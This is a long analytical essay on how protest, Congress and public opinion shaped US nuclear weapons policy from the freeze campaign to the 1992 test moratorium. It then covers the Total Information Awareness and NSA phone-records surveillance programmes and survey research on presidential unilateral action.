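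The White House also tried to break up the freeze coalition. Catholic bishops were preparing a letter against the arms race, and Reagan needed the Catholic voters he had won in 1980. An unsigned letter that circulated in the administration in December 1982 recommended using the issue of abortion to divide the bishops from their allies. In remarks quoted in a Reagan Library file, Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped instigate the big demonstrations. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" before an audience of evangelicals, then announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. Maar argues that this plan took away the campaign's momentum. It offered frightened voters a different escape from nuclear war, through more weapons research.

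Peterson concludes that Reagan saw the freeze as a problem of domestic politics and never seriously considered it as a policy. Reagan's budget proposals support this conclusion, since they raised military spending from $162 billion in 1981 to $343 billion in 1986. Peterson writes that the build-up "continued unabated". He accuses Wittner of giving the movement too much credit for ending the arms race, arguing that the movement had lost its force before the 1984 election.

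The record of the arms talks supports Peterson less. Reagan took office with advisers who mostly distrusted arms control, and he had denounced the SALT II treaty, which Carter had signed but the Senate had never ratified. Yet he kept within its limits for years, even though his officials believed the Soviet Union was violating it. After the 1984 election his secretary of state, George Shultz, was still warning him that Congress would not pay for important weapons without serious negotiations.

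Reagan's first offer, in November 1981, was the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel the cruise and Pershing II missiles if the Soviet Union removed its own intermediate-range missiles. The offer came too early for the American freeze campaign to take much credit for it. According to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*, the administration worried mainly about European protesters until the end of 1981 and turned to the American ones only the following spring. Reagan wrote that the offer came from "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". On the night he announced it, the American diplomat Richard Burt joked to the campaigner Mary Kaldor that the government had got the idea from her movement's banners.

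Officials disagreed about whether the offer was sincere. Thomas Graham, a senior arms-control official, said those behind it wanted the talks to fail so that the missiles could be deployed. Others denied this, but Richard Perle, who devised the offer, recalled that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger resisted it because he "was afraid the Soviets would accept it". Weinberger gave in partly because the offer would put Moscow on the defensive. In March 1983, with the talks stalled and the allies nervous, Reagan shelved the offer and proposed equal numbers of missiles on each side.

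Reagan's own position changed more than his advisers wanted. In October 1983 he told Shultz that he might go to see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. He called publicly for a world without them on 16 January 1984, in a speech whose ending he wrote himself. His campaign strategist Richard Wirthlin considered fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability" in that year's election, so the speech was politically useful. But as early as 1945, Reagan had belonged to a group that favoured abolishing atomic weapons. The protests may have given him a political reason to act on a belief he already held, which would explain why he kept pursuing disarmament after his last election.

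### The MX and the price of a vote

The MX campaign had more success against an actual weapon than the freeze did. The Mormon Church's opposition to basing the missile in Utah and Nevada was particularly awkward for Reagan, because Utah was among the most Republican states and nobody could plausibly call the church's conservative leaders Soviet dupes. After losing the desert sites, the government had nowhere convincing to put the missile.

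The administration next proposed packing the silos close together, a scheme called "densepack". Congress was not persuaded. Cockburn and Ridgeway explain that in December 1982 it refused to fund production until the administration presented an adequate basing plan. Local opponents had created a technical problem that members of Congress could cite without calling themselves opponents of nuclear weapons.

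The eventual limit of 50 missiles also affected the talks with Moscow. Shultz complained that, given the political climate, the United States "could not keep pace" in building and deploying land-based missiles. If Congress would not pay for more American missiles, only a treaty reducing the Soviet force could narrow the gap. Frank Carlucci, later Reagan's defence secretary, agreed that the difficulty in deploying the MX "tended to drive the arms control process". McFarlane said the administration, in turn, needed "an arms control policy worthy of the name" to get the money.

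Supporters of the build-up could fairly reply that a president who cannot deploy his own missiles has less to trade. That may have been true of the MX, but the United States and the Soviet Union still signed the START I treaty, which cut their long-range arsenals, after Reagan had left office.

### Five million marchers

In the autumn of 1983 an estimated five million people demonstrated against nuclear weapons, most visibly in the West European countries that were about to receive new American missiles. British, Dutch, West German and Scandinavian groups that had been small a few years earlier could now fill city centres, with support from churches, unions and social democratic parties. The missiles still began to arrive late that year, as NATO had scheduled.

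The governments were certainly frightened. Kenneth Adelman, who directed the US arms control agency, recalled that they were "nervous about their public, scared to death". Weinberger said that more and more defence ministers urged him to seek an agreement as the demonstrations grew. The Dutch government, unsure of winning a vote in parliament, postponed its decision until 1985.

Yet the electoral threat was weaker than the size of the crowds suggested. Earlier in 1983, voters in West Germany and Britain had elected conservative governments that supported the missiles. The marchers could not make the missiles the deciding issue for every voter, and someone who opposed them might still vote for such a government because of taxes or jobs.

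The allies had also learned from the neutron bomb that a weapons plan could fail when each government waited for another to go first. This time they had made a joint commitment in 1979, and a retreat would have embarrassed all of them. The Soviet Union was adding about one SS-20 a week, which made the threat easy to explain. And no American president was privately hoping for a way out, as Carter had been in 1978.

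The protests affected the negotiations, but partly in a way that helped deployment. Shultz explained that Europeans would accept the missiles only if they believed "there was an honest-to-God negotiation going on". In mid-1982 the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, took an informal walk in the woods with his Soviet counterpart and suggested giving up the Pershings in return for fewer SS-20s, but nothing came of it. Still, each new American offer gave nervous European ministers something to show their parliaments, as Meyer's account of arms talks would predict.

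### Who removed the missiles

In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which got rid of the missiles on both sides. Its terms were essentially the zero option of 1981. Historians and former officials have argued ever since about whether the marchers, NATO's firmness or Gorbachev deserves the credit.

In 1981 Moscow refused to trade missiles it had already deployed for American ones that did not yet exist. It accepted in 1987, when the American missiles were in place. Those who credit firmness for the treaty can point to this sequence, and any account that credits the protest movement has to explain it. Had the protesters won in 1983, the Soviet Union would have had less reason to give up its SS-20s, and both sides might have kept weapons that the treaty destroyed.

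But the American missiles had been in Europe for more than three years before Gorbachev made the decisive offer, and they had not made his predecessors give way. Until February 1987 Gorbachev refused to agree a deal on the missiles unless Reagan also accepted limits on missile defence. Then he separated the two issues, as American and Soviet scientists opposed to the arms race had urged him to. Notes of the Politburo meeting record him calling the move "our response to the state of public opinion around the world".

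This private remark is valuable evidence, but it doesn't prove that he gave in to protesters. He may have seen that a popular offer would trap Reagan, in which case he was using Western opinion as much as obeying it. War on the Rocks notes that William Taubman's biography of Gorbachev gives the American military build-up only a small part in his decisions. There is more direct evidence that the peace movement influenced him. He often met its leaders and said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the conclusions of doctors', scientists' and antiwar groups.

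The trap worked because Reagan had promised the zero option in 1981. Shultz said that going back on it would have been "political dynamite", and Adelman recalled that "we had to take yes for an answer". Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had always disliked the offer and had accepted it hoping that Moscow would not. Robert Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, accused Reagan of forcing the treaty on the allies. Some of the strongest advocates of taking a firm line with Moscow had not wanted the treaty that was later credited to that approach.

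The most convincing account is that European protest, NATO's missile deployment and Gorbachev each explain a different part of the agreement. Protest best explains the terms, since NATO would hardly have proposed the zero option without it. Deployment gave Moscow a reason to accept those terms. Gorbachev explains the timing, because the same protests and missiles had produced no agreement under earlier Soviet leaders. The marches of 1983 failed to stop deployment, but the offer NATO had made in 1981 to calm public opposition became the basis for removing the missiles in 1987.

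### A test site in Kazakhstan

Soviet leaders did not have to worry about losing elections in the early 1980s, and they harassed or imprisoned members of small independent peace groups. By 1989 conditions had changed enough for a mass movement to form against the nuclear test site near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov launched it that February by protesting on television about radioactive gas that had escaped from underground tests.

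The leaks gave people living near Semipalatinsk a reason to object to nuclear testing, one that people elsewhere had lost when tests moved underground. They called their movement Nevada-Semipalatinsk, after the American and Soviet test sites. According to Wittner, large demonstrations at the Nevada site had inspired them. The name made it harder to accuse them of wanting to disarm only their own country.

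The Soviet military carried out its last test at Semipalatinsk in October 1989, and Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site in August 1991. The military also had Novaya Zemlya, a group of Arctic islands with few inhabitants to protest, where it exploded the last Soviet test bomb in October 1990. Russia kept that site after the Soviet Union broke up, so Wittner goes too far in crediting the movement with forcing the closure of the Soviet "testing sites".

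Gorbachev's relaxation of censorship, known as *glasnost*, made the movement possible. A few years earlier, no Soviet broadcaster would have let a poet attack the nuclear programme. In March 1989 the country held its first elections in decades in which many voters had a real choice of candidates, and Suleimenov won a seat in the new parliament. Local politicians could now gain by taking up a popular complaint. Gorbachev was also an unusually receptive opponent. He had earlier halted Soviet tests unilaterally for a time, on the advice of Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist who helped lead an international doctors' campaign against nuclear war.

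The closure depended on the weakness of the central government. Nazarbayev closed the site only days after hardliners had failed to overthrow Gorbachev, when Moscow was losing control of the republics and their leaders were claiming powers of their own. Protest had made the site unpopular, but a republic could not have shut a major Soviet weapons facility while the Soviet state was still strong. The case therefore gives little reason to expect similar success under a government that controls the press and holds its territory firmly.

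### The American moratorium of 1992

American campaigners had tried for years to stop nuclear testing through Congress. In 1986 the House voted 268 to 148 to urge Reagan to resume talks on a complete test ban (Los Angeles Times, *The House*), but that resolution was also non-binding, and the tests continued.

In 1991 a first-term member of the House, who owed his seat partly to peace groups and had joined the demonstrations in Nevada, agreed to sponsor a bill to cut off funding for nuclear tests. The law Congress passed the next year stopped American tests for nine months and put strict conditions on any that followed. It also required the government to negotiate a test ban and to end American testing by late 1996. Hatfield, whose freeze amendment had caught Kehler's attention in 1980, was one of its Senate sponsors.

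President George H. W. Bush disliked the testing limits, but Congress had put them in a large energy spending bill that also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state. He signed the bill a few weeks before a presidential election, so supporters of the moratorium never had to override a veto. The freeze campaign had won a larger public following, but its resolution did not bind Reagan, whereas this law controlled what the weapons laboratories could spend.

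The end of the Cold War helped at least as much as the method. By the autumn of 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia was not testing, so American officials could not easily argue that a rival would pull ahead. The Kazakh movement had contributed to Russia's pause by making it harder for Moscow to test. Its influence on the votes in Washington was probably indirect, and the Soviet collapse would have weakened the case for American testing even without the movement.

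Despite the law, Bill Clinton began to back away from a test ban in 1993, his first year as president, until disarmament groups and their allies in Congress mounted another campaign. He then extended the moratorium and pressed other nuclear powers to join it. Governments signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996, but the US Senate, by then under Republican control, later rejected it.

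## Total Information Awareness and the phone-records programme, 2002 to 2020

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government tried two ways of finding terrorists in the records of everyday life. The first was an open Pentagon research project. Congress cut off its money in 2003, but important parts of the research moved to another agency. The second was a secret National Security Agency (NSA) programme that had been collecting Americans' phone records for more than a decade when a contractor leaked proof of it. That programme eventually closed.

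### What Poindexter wanted to build

In October 2001 John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, proposed "A Manhattan Project for Counter-Terrorism" to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops new technology for the Pentagon. According to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006), he suggested housing the staff behind high fences and concertina wire to remind them how serious the work was. He had first meant to classify the project, but it went ahead in the open, which helped to attract new ideas. In January 2002 DARPA set up an Information Awareness Office with Poindexter in charge.

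Total Information Awareness (TIA) relied on the fact that people planning an attack leave records, because they have to travel, buy things and communicate. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) describes the example that inspired it. The hijackers had taken flying lessons without caring about take-off or landing, bought one-way tickets late and in cash, and made telephone calls that linked them to one another. Each of these acts could have been legal, but together they might have been a warning. TIA would search enormous numbers of transactions for such combinations, and only then identify the people involved. Under the 1978 surveillance Act, by contrast, officials had to start with a particular target.

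Estimates of the cost varied because people counted different things. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, the system itself had a budget of $10 million in fiscal 2003, the figure Pentagon officials quoted. The 16 research efforts that might contribute to it had a combined budget of $137.5 million, including that $10 million, and DARPA requested $169.2 million for them for 2004.

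The same study used invented figures to show why the system might not work. Suppose analysts narrow their search to a million records, 5,000 of which belong to terrorists, and the software flags 30 per cent of the terrorists and 30 per cent of everyone else. It finds 1,500 terrorists and 298,500 other people, so investigators have to check 200 people for each terrorist. Experts thought the number of al-Qaeda members in the country was in the hundreds. With 500 terrorists among the million, the ratio would be 2,000 to one. DARPA replied that it would apply several different checks, so that few innocent people would fail them all. That helps only if the checks wrongly flag different people, and there were very few known terrorists on whom to test the system.

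DARPA also paid for research on protecting privacy. One team was designing a "privacy appliance", a device that would sit between the analyst and the data. It would block queries that could identify ordinary citizens, release names only to authorised users and keep a permanent record of every search. The National Research Council doubted that this would be enough, because data that are safe to release separately from two databases can identify people when combined.

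### An easy target

In November 2002 the New York Times columnist William Safire warned readers that their every purchase, prescription and email would go into one government database, "the supersnoop's dream". Safire was a conservative who had worked for Richard Nixon, so the White House could not easily dismiss him as a partisan critic. He also reminded readers of the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan's officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund Nicaraguan rebels. A jury had convicted Poindexter of five felonies over the affair. An appeals court overturned the convictions because prosecutors could not prove they had built their case without help from the testimony he gave Congress under immunity, according to CBS News' *Poindexter Quits Over Betting Flap*.

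The project's name hurt it, and so did its office's logo, which showed an eye on top of a pyramid looking at the globe. *The Logo That Took Down DARPA's Information Awareness Office* (Government Executive, 2015) reports that Poindexter's deputy, Robert Popp, drew the logo after noticing a dollar bill in his change from lunch. He had meant it for scientists and engineers. Annie Jacobsen, who wrote a history of DARPA, believes the reaction to the logo largely caused the project's downfall.

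That probably overstates the logo's effect, but publicity did matter. A similar $64 million research programme, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, survived untouched at the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a little-known intelligence research unit at NSA headquarters. *Bride of "TIA" Lives* (2003) quotes Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists attributing its survival to its "minimal public profile" and the lack of "a polarizing figure like Adm. Poindexter". The comparison cannot separate the two explanations, since few people had heard of the programme.

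### From the Wyden amendment to the ban

On 14 January 2003 nine organisations wrote to the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee asking Congress to stop TIA. The letter, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (2003), was signed by groups that agreed on little else, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Conservative Union, Americans for Tax Reform and Eagle Forum.

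Later that month Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, offered an amendment to a large spending bill. The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record's *Making Further Continuing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2003* (2003), would stop research money unless the administration reported to Congress on the project's costs, likely effectiveness and effect on privacy, or the president certified that stopping would endanger national security. No agency could deploy any part of TIA, or transfer it to another agency, unless a law specifically authorised it. But the amendment exempted military operations abroad and foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against foreigners.

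The Senate adopted Wyden's amendment unanimously. His co-sponsors were Democrats, but Roll Call's *Surveillance Program Tramples Rights* (2003) lists the Republicans Ted Stevens and Chuck Grassley among the amendment's supporters. The Pentagon then announced new boards to oversee the project, which the ACLU described as a last-minute attempt to kill the amendment. House and Senate negotiators kept it, and the final version gave the administration 90 days to report.

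In May the Pentagon delivered its report and renamed the project Terrorism Information Awareness. The project might have survived in this restricted form if Poindexter's office had avoided further trouble. But in July, Wyden and another Democratic senator, Byron Dorgan, publicised the office's plan for an online market in which traders would bet on events in the Middle East. A contractor's web page had suggested the assassination of Yasser Arafat as a possible bet. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, and Poindexter announced his resignation in August.

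The House wanted to let the research continue but forbid its use against Americans without Congress's approval. The Senate voted to give it no money, and in September the negotiators accepted the Senate's position. George W. Bush supported TIA, but the ban was part of a $368 billion defence bill, which Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* reports the Senate passed by 95 votes to 0. To save the project, Bush would have had to veto the Pentagon's budget while American troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Opponents of nuclear testing had benefited from a similar arrangement in 1992.

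### The exception for foreign intelligence

As printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), the ban covered "any successor program" anywhere in the federal government, as well as the separate components that DARPA had developed. But it did not apply to "Processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", a programme described only in a classified annex and funded from the intelligence budget. Agencies could use these tools only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens, but the law did not limit research in this way.

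Wyden said that "the lights are out". Stevens, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, had already said that the agreement moved the project out of DARPA without eliminating it, according to CBS News' *Pentagon Terror Spy Lab Closed*. A senior Senate aide confirmed that some of the software would go to intelligence agencies but could not say which, because the details were secret. The executive could relocate the work without defying Congress because legislators had written the exception themselves. The cross-party coalition that could pass a ban unanimously had not agreed to give up the tools altogether.

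The Associated Press reported the transfers within five months, in Sniffen's *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (2004). The projects' new names and destinations came out two years later, when documents obtained for National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) showed that two of the most important parts had gone to ARDA. The prototype system that tied the other tools together became "Basketball", and Genoa II, software to help analysts and policymakers anticipate attacks, became "Topsail". The money continued, often under the same contracts. An executive at the prototype's main contractor had told subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward", and a colleague reminded staff to refer to TIA as terminated.

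That February Wyden asked intelligence chiefs at a public hearing whether Poindexter's projects had moved to their agencies. The director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI said they did not know. Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA until 2005, replied that he would like to answer in closed session.

ARDA also took over the network on which agencies tested TIA's tools. By August 2003 the network had 320 users, including analysts at the NSA, so there was demand for it inside the government. But according to Government Executive, ARDA dropped the privacy research and abandoned the audit trails that would have recorded any abuse. The National Research Council concluded that Congress had driven the work out of public view and freed it from the earlier legal restrictions. On this view, the backlash left Americans with less protection than Wyden's initial amendment had given them.

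The opponents did force DARPA to stop work on scanning Americans' commercial records and on recognising people at a distance by their walk. The law also barred agencies from using the relocated tools against citizens at home, although outsiders had no way to check whether they obeyed. Even relocated projects could lose their funding. By early 2006 the Air Force office that managed Topsail's contracts said it was cancelling them for lack of funds. But TIA was only one of many data-mining projects. Congress's auditors counted 199 across the government, 122 of which used personal information, according to ASIS International's *Digging Deeper into Data Mining* (2004).

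### What the NSA was already doing

While Congress argued over TIA, which was still a prototype, the NSA was already collecting Americans' data. On 4 October 2001 Bush had secretly authorised the agency to intercept communications into and out of the United States without the court orders that the 1978 Act required. By mid-2002 it was also gathering huge amounts of phone and internet data and could not find software to sort them. Two former officials told Government Executive that the NSA had tried some of TIA's tools, but that they could not handle the volume of data and crashed. Another thought Hayden had avoided supporting TIA in public because the attention might raise questions about his own agency's activities.

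The New York Times revealed the warrantless interception in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request. The disclosure did not end the practice. In 2008 Congress gave much of it a legal basis, now known as Section 702, and barred lawsuits against the phone companies that had helped.

The phone-records programme attracted less attention. USA Today reported in May 2006 that the NSA was building a database of Americans' calls, but officials would not confirm it and some phone companies denied taking part. The same month, the secret surveillance court began to authorise the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the 2001 attacks. That section let the FBI demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that every American's call records were relevant because analysts could not know in advance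 which ones they would need.

Section 215 had a sunset clause, and Congress renewed it in 2011 for another four years. Wyden, by then on the Senate intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government interpreted the law, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining that interpretation. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered, "No, sir."

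On 5 June 2013 The Guardian published a court order that required a branch of Verizon, one of the largest phone companies, to give the NSA daily records of all its customers' calls. The records covered the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. Edward Snowden, a contractor, had leaked the order. The earlier newspaper report had relied on unnamed sources, but now the public could read an order signed by a judge, and officials soon admitted that the programme existed.

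### Closing the phone-records programme

Seven weeks later, two Michigan representatives, the libertarian Republican Justin Amash and the liberal Democrat John Conyers, tried to stop the programme through the defence appropriation. Their amendment would have barred the NSA from using Section 215 to collect the records of people who were not under investigation. The White House and the leaders of both parties in the House opposed it. It lost by 205 votes to 217, with 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats in favour. If seven opponents had switched sides, it would have passed the House, though the Senate or the president could still have stopped it.

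The permanent intelligence committees were slower to turn against the programme. Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, had co-sponsored Wyden's amendment against TIA in 2003. Ten years later, as chair of the Senate intelligence committee, she promoted the FISA Improvements Act, which she presented as a limit on the NSA. In December 2013, 54 organisations urged Congress to reject it. Common Dreams' *54 Civil Liberties and Public Interest Organizations Oppose the FISA Improvements Act* (2013) reports that legal experts thought the bill would authorise the worst of the surveillance.

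In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. By three votes to two, it concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. Earlier that month, Barack Obama had said he wanted to end bulk collection in its existing form.

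The first attempt at a new law failed in the Senate despite the president's support. Most Republican senators wanted to keep the programme, and 58 votes were not enough to end debate.

| Date | Vote | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | House, Amash-Conyers amendment | 205 | 217 | Failed |
| May 2014 | House, first USA FREEDOM Act | 303 | 121 | Passed |
| November 2014 | Senate, motion to take up a stronger version | 58 | 42 | Failed, as it needed 60 |
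| 13 May 2015 | House, new USA FREEDOM Act | 338 | 88 | Passed |
| 23 May 2015 | Senate, motion to take up the House bill | 57 | 42 | Failed, as it needed 60 |
| 2 June 2015 | Senate, USA FREEDOM Act | 67 | 32 | Passed |

On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. The judges rejected the government's reading of "relevant", but they did not order an immediate halt because Congress was debating the law, which would expire on 1 June.

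Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, wanted to renew the section unchanged. He could block the House's bill but could not find the votes for even a two-month extension. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected to shorter extensions. The power lapsed, and two days later the Senate passed the House's bill.

The USA FREEDOM Act left the records with the phone companies. The NSA now needed a court order based on a specific search term, such as a suspect's number, and could obtain the records of people up to two steps away in the chain of calls. Bulk collection stopped at the end of November 2015.

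The replacement did not last long either. In 2018 the NSA began deleting all the call records collected under the new system, because companies had sent it some that it had no right to hold. It stopped using the system in early 2019. The oversight board reported in February 2020 that the system had cost $100 million over four years and had only twice produced information that the FBI did not already have. Donald Trump's administration still asked Congress to keep the legal power. Section 215 expired in March 2020, except for investigations already under way, and the two houses never agreed on a renewal.

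### Why one moved and the other closed

The sunset clause was probably the most important legislative advantage that opponents of the phone-records programme had. They fell short of a majority in the Amash-Conyers vote of 2013, which showed that exposure alone was not enough, but in 2015 they only had to block a renewal. A sunset clause works only if people know what is about to expire, and the programme had survived its 2011 deadline because most voters had never heard of it.

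The programme's low value made it easier for Obama to give up. He had defended it in June 2013, but changed his position after his own advisers and the oversight board found no attacks it had prevented. The 2015 bill passed with just over two-thirds of the vote in the Senate and well over that in the House, enough to override a veto, though some of those legislators might have voted differently if the president had opposed it. The two dissenters on the oversight board thought the majority had undervalued the records, which could also reassure investigators that a foreign plot had no American connections. But the NSA itself gave up the replacement system before Congress let the law expire.

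Intelligence agencies had more data than they could analyse, so they wanted TIA's tools even though the tools were unproven, and they could pay for them through the secret budget. The work was also easy to move because it consisted mainly of software, contracts and a small group of specialists. The phone-records programme, by contrast, needed a continuing supply of data from companies that would not provide it without a legal order. Once the law no longer allowed those orders, moving the programme to another office would not have restored the supply.

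Technology companies helped the reformers but were probably not decisive. Snowden's documents had also described how the NSA obtained data from Google, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, and the companies feared losing foreign customers. In December 2013 they and several others formed a coalition to lobby for limits on surveillance, and they later backed the USA FREEDOM Act. But the NSA obtained their customers' data mostly under Section 702, which the Act left largely unchanged. If corporate pressure had been the main force, Congress would more likely have changed that section first.

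Some phone surveillance may also have continued by other means. The NSA closed a similar programme for Americans' email records in 2011. In November 2015 Charlie Savage reported in The New York Times that, according to an internal NSA document, the agency could by then get much of the same information in other ways, including by collecting it abroad, where the 1978 Act mostly did not apply. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the same is true of phone records.

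## Tests of whether public opinion restrains presidents and weapons policy

Each programme from the nuclear tests to the phone records happened only once, so nobody can observe what Congress would have done in 2015 without the Snowden leak. Since about 2010 political scientists have looked for evidence that they can count or repeat. Some have compared presidents' orders with their approval ratings. Many more have run survey experiments, in which people read slightly different versions of a story and then answer the same question. Researchers assign the versions at random, so a large difference in the answers almost certainly comes from the change in the story.

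### Law, politics or the agencies themselves

Two American law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that law does little to restrain a modern president. Congress and the courts usually learn of a decision late, know less about it than the executive does, and defer to the president in an emergency. Posner and Vermeule think the statutes Congress passed in the 1970s to control presidents have done little to change this. They argue that presidents hold back because they have to win elections and keep the public's trust. A president whom voters distrust will struggle to get support even for sensible policies, and so may voluntarily accept limits, such as appointing members of the other party or letting an independent commission examine the evidence.

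Posner and Vermeule support this with legal reasoning and examples rather than a statistical test. The end of bulk phone-records collection fits their theory only partly. Barack Obama changed his position after outside reviewers reported, but an expiring statute forced Congress to act. The theory also has an obvious gap on secret programmes.

Michael Glennon, who teaches international law at Tufts University, doubts that elections matter much in this field. In *National Security and Double Government* (2014), he asks why Obama continued so many of the George W. Bush security policies he had criticised as a candidate. He argues that several hundred senior officials in the military, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies make most of the policy, while the president, Congress and the courts mainly lend it legitimacy. He thinks this can happen without a conspiracy, because officials rarely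 suffer for exaggerating a threat but may be ruined if they miss an attack, and a president who overrules the experts will take the blame if they turn out to be right.

Continuity between two presidents is weak evidence for Glennon's argument, because electoral pressure could also produce it. Voters would have punished either president for another attack like the one in September 2001, so both had a reason to keep the same programmes. Stronger evidence would be a case in which the public and the president both wanted a programme stopped and an agency continued it anyway. The case of Total Information Awareness comes fairly close, but Congress itself had written the exception that let the work continue.

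### Approval ratings and executive orders

In *Does Public Opinion Constrain Presidential Unilateralism?*, Christenson and Kriner (2019) used data to test part of the claim about politics, that public opinion restrains presidents. A president acts unilaterally by changing policy without a new law, most visibly through an executive order, a published instruction to government departments and agencies. If the claim is right, an unpopular president should issue fewer orders.

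A simple correlation could mislead, because orders may also change a president's popularity. Christenson and Kriner therefore used a method called vector autoregression, which predicts each series from the past values of both. In simplified form, the equation for orders is

E(t) = a + b × E(t − 1) + c × A(t − 1) + error

where E is the number of executive orders in a period, A is the approval rating, and t − 1 is the period before. A second equation predicts approval in the same way. If c is zero, knowing last period's approval does not improve a forecast based on past orders alone. If c is positive, presidents tend to issue more orders after their approval has risen and fewer after it has fallen. Statisticians call this Granger causality, though it establishes only that one series helps to predict the other.

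In *The Myth of the Imperial Presidency*, Christenson and Kriner found a positive relationship between presidents' popularity and their willingness to act alone. They conclude that popular presidents feel free to pursue their own plans, while unpopular ones hold back because acting alone could provoke opponents and endanger later initiatives. This contradicts a common picture of the weak president who turns to executive orders because Congress will not cooperate.

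An outside event can still change both approval ratings and the number of executive orders. The attacks of 2001 raised Bush's approval to around 90 per cent and also gave him reasons to issue new orders, and a forecasting equation cannot easily separate the two effects. Donald Trump's second term is also an awkward case because he began it in 2025 with a large number of executive orders and only middling approval ratings.

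Christenson and Kriner counted only orders that the public could read, which is a more basic problem for weapons and surveillance. Bush secretly authorised warrantless interception in October 2001, so his order would not appear in such a count. A president worried about approval might issue fewer public orders and more secret ones, which would look like restraint in the data.

### Whether voters mind a president acting alone

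Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski believe that Americans dislike unilateral power no matter who uses it. In *Unilateral powers, public opinion, and the presidency*, they reported four nationally representative surveys in which support for such powers stayed low. People who approved of the current president were more favourable, but beliefs about the rule of law also influenced the answers.

In *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, Reeves and Rogowski used experiments to estimate how much public approval a president loses by acting alone. The loss was greatest among people who agreed with the president's goal, probably because those who opposed it had little approval left to withdraw. If the finding is right, a president who bypasses Congress loses approval among the people whose support the policy needs. Reeves and Rogowski extended the work in *No Blank Check*, with surveys and experiments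 from 2017 to 2020 that also tested the effects of a crisis and of opposition from Congress.

Christenson and Kriner ran five experiments for *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?* (2017) to test whether people judge unilateral presidential action by constitutional principle, by party or by whether they like the policy. Their later book says that few Americans instinctively recoil from such action. But in the five experiments they reported in *Mobilizing the Public Against the President* (2017), support for a president's action fell when members of Congress objected, across a range of policy areas. Objections to the policy reduced support as much as constitutional objections did.

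If Reeves and Rogowski are right, a president risks some public support simply by acting alone. Christenson and Kriner argue instead that the risk is small until a legislator or judge complains publicly. The history of surveillance fits Christenson and Kriner's account better, since few people objected to the government's reading of Section 215 while Ron Wyden was unable to explain it publicly.

Public support for limits on presidents also weakens when people consider a threat. Voice of the People's *Americans Want To Rein In Presidential Power* cites one poll in which only 14 per cent would let a president disobey a federal court. In another, about 30 per cent would allow it if the ruling could hinder efforts to prevent a terrorist attack. Different organisations ran the two polls, so the exact gap means little. The difference still matters because a security agency can nearly always describe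 its work as preventing attacks.

A reviewer in Law & Liberty's *Checking the American Presidency* objects that a general dislike of presidential overreach does not restrain presidents, and that the old formal checks do. The reviewer cites the constitutional amendment limiting presidents to two terms and the statute governing how agencies make rules, both of which Congress produced after Franklin Roosevelt's long presidency. Both laws outlasted the political mood of their time, but a political reaction produced them, so it is hard to credit either the law or the reaction alone.

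American attacks on Iran have since provided a harder test than any questionnaire. Voters had the attitude that Reeves and Rogowski describe, but it did not stop the attacks of June 2025 or February 2026. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *More Americans Oppose Than Support US Strikes Against Iran*, a survey from 20 to 23 June 2025, 35 per cent opposed strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities and 27 per cent supported them, with many undecided. The United States struck the facilities that month. It attacked Iran again, with Israel, at the end of February 2026. Smeltz, Kafura and El Baz (2026), in *Majority of Americans Say Congress' Approval Needed for US Strikes in Iran*, found that most people thought the president needed Congress's approval beforehand. Members of Congress were still calling for a vote after the bombing had begun.

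Public opinion may matter more over time. Researchers at UMass Amherst were in the middle of a survey when the 2025 bombing of Iran took place. *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans' Support of President's Sole Authority* reports that the share of Americans with military training who wanted the president alone to control nuclear weapons fell by 10 percentage points as the crisis went on. The president's legal authority did not change, but Congress would find it easier to limit that authority if people with military training supported the change.

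### What legislators do when they know what voters want

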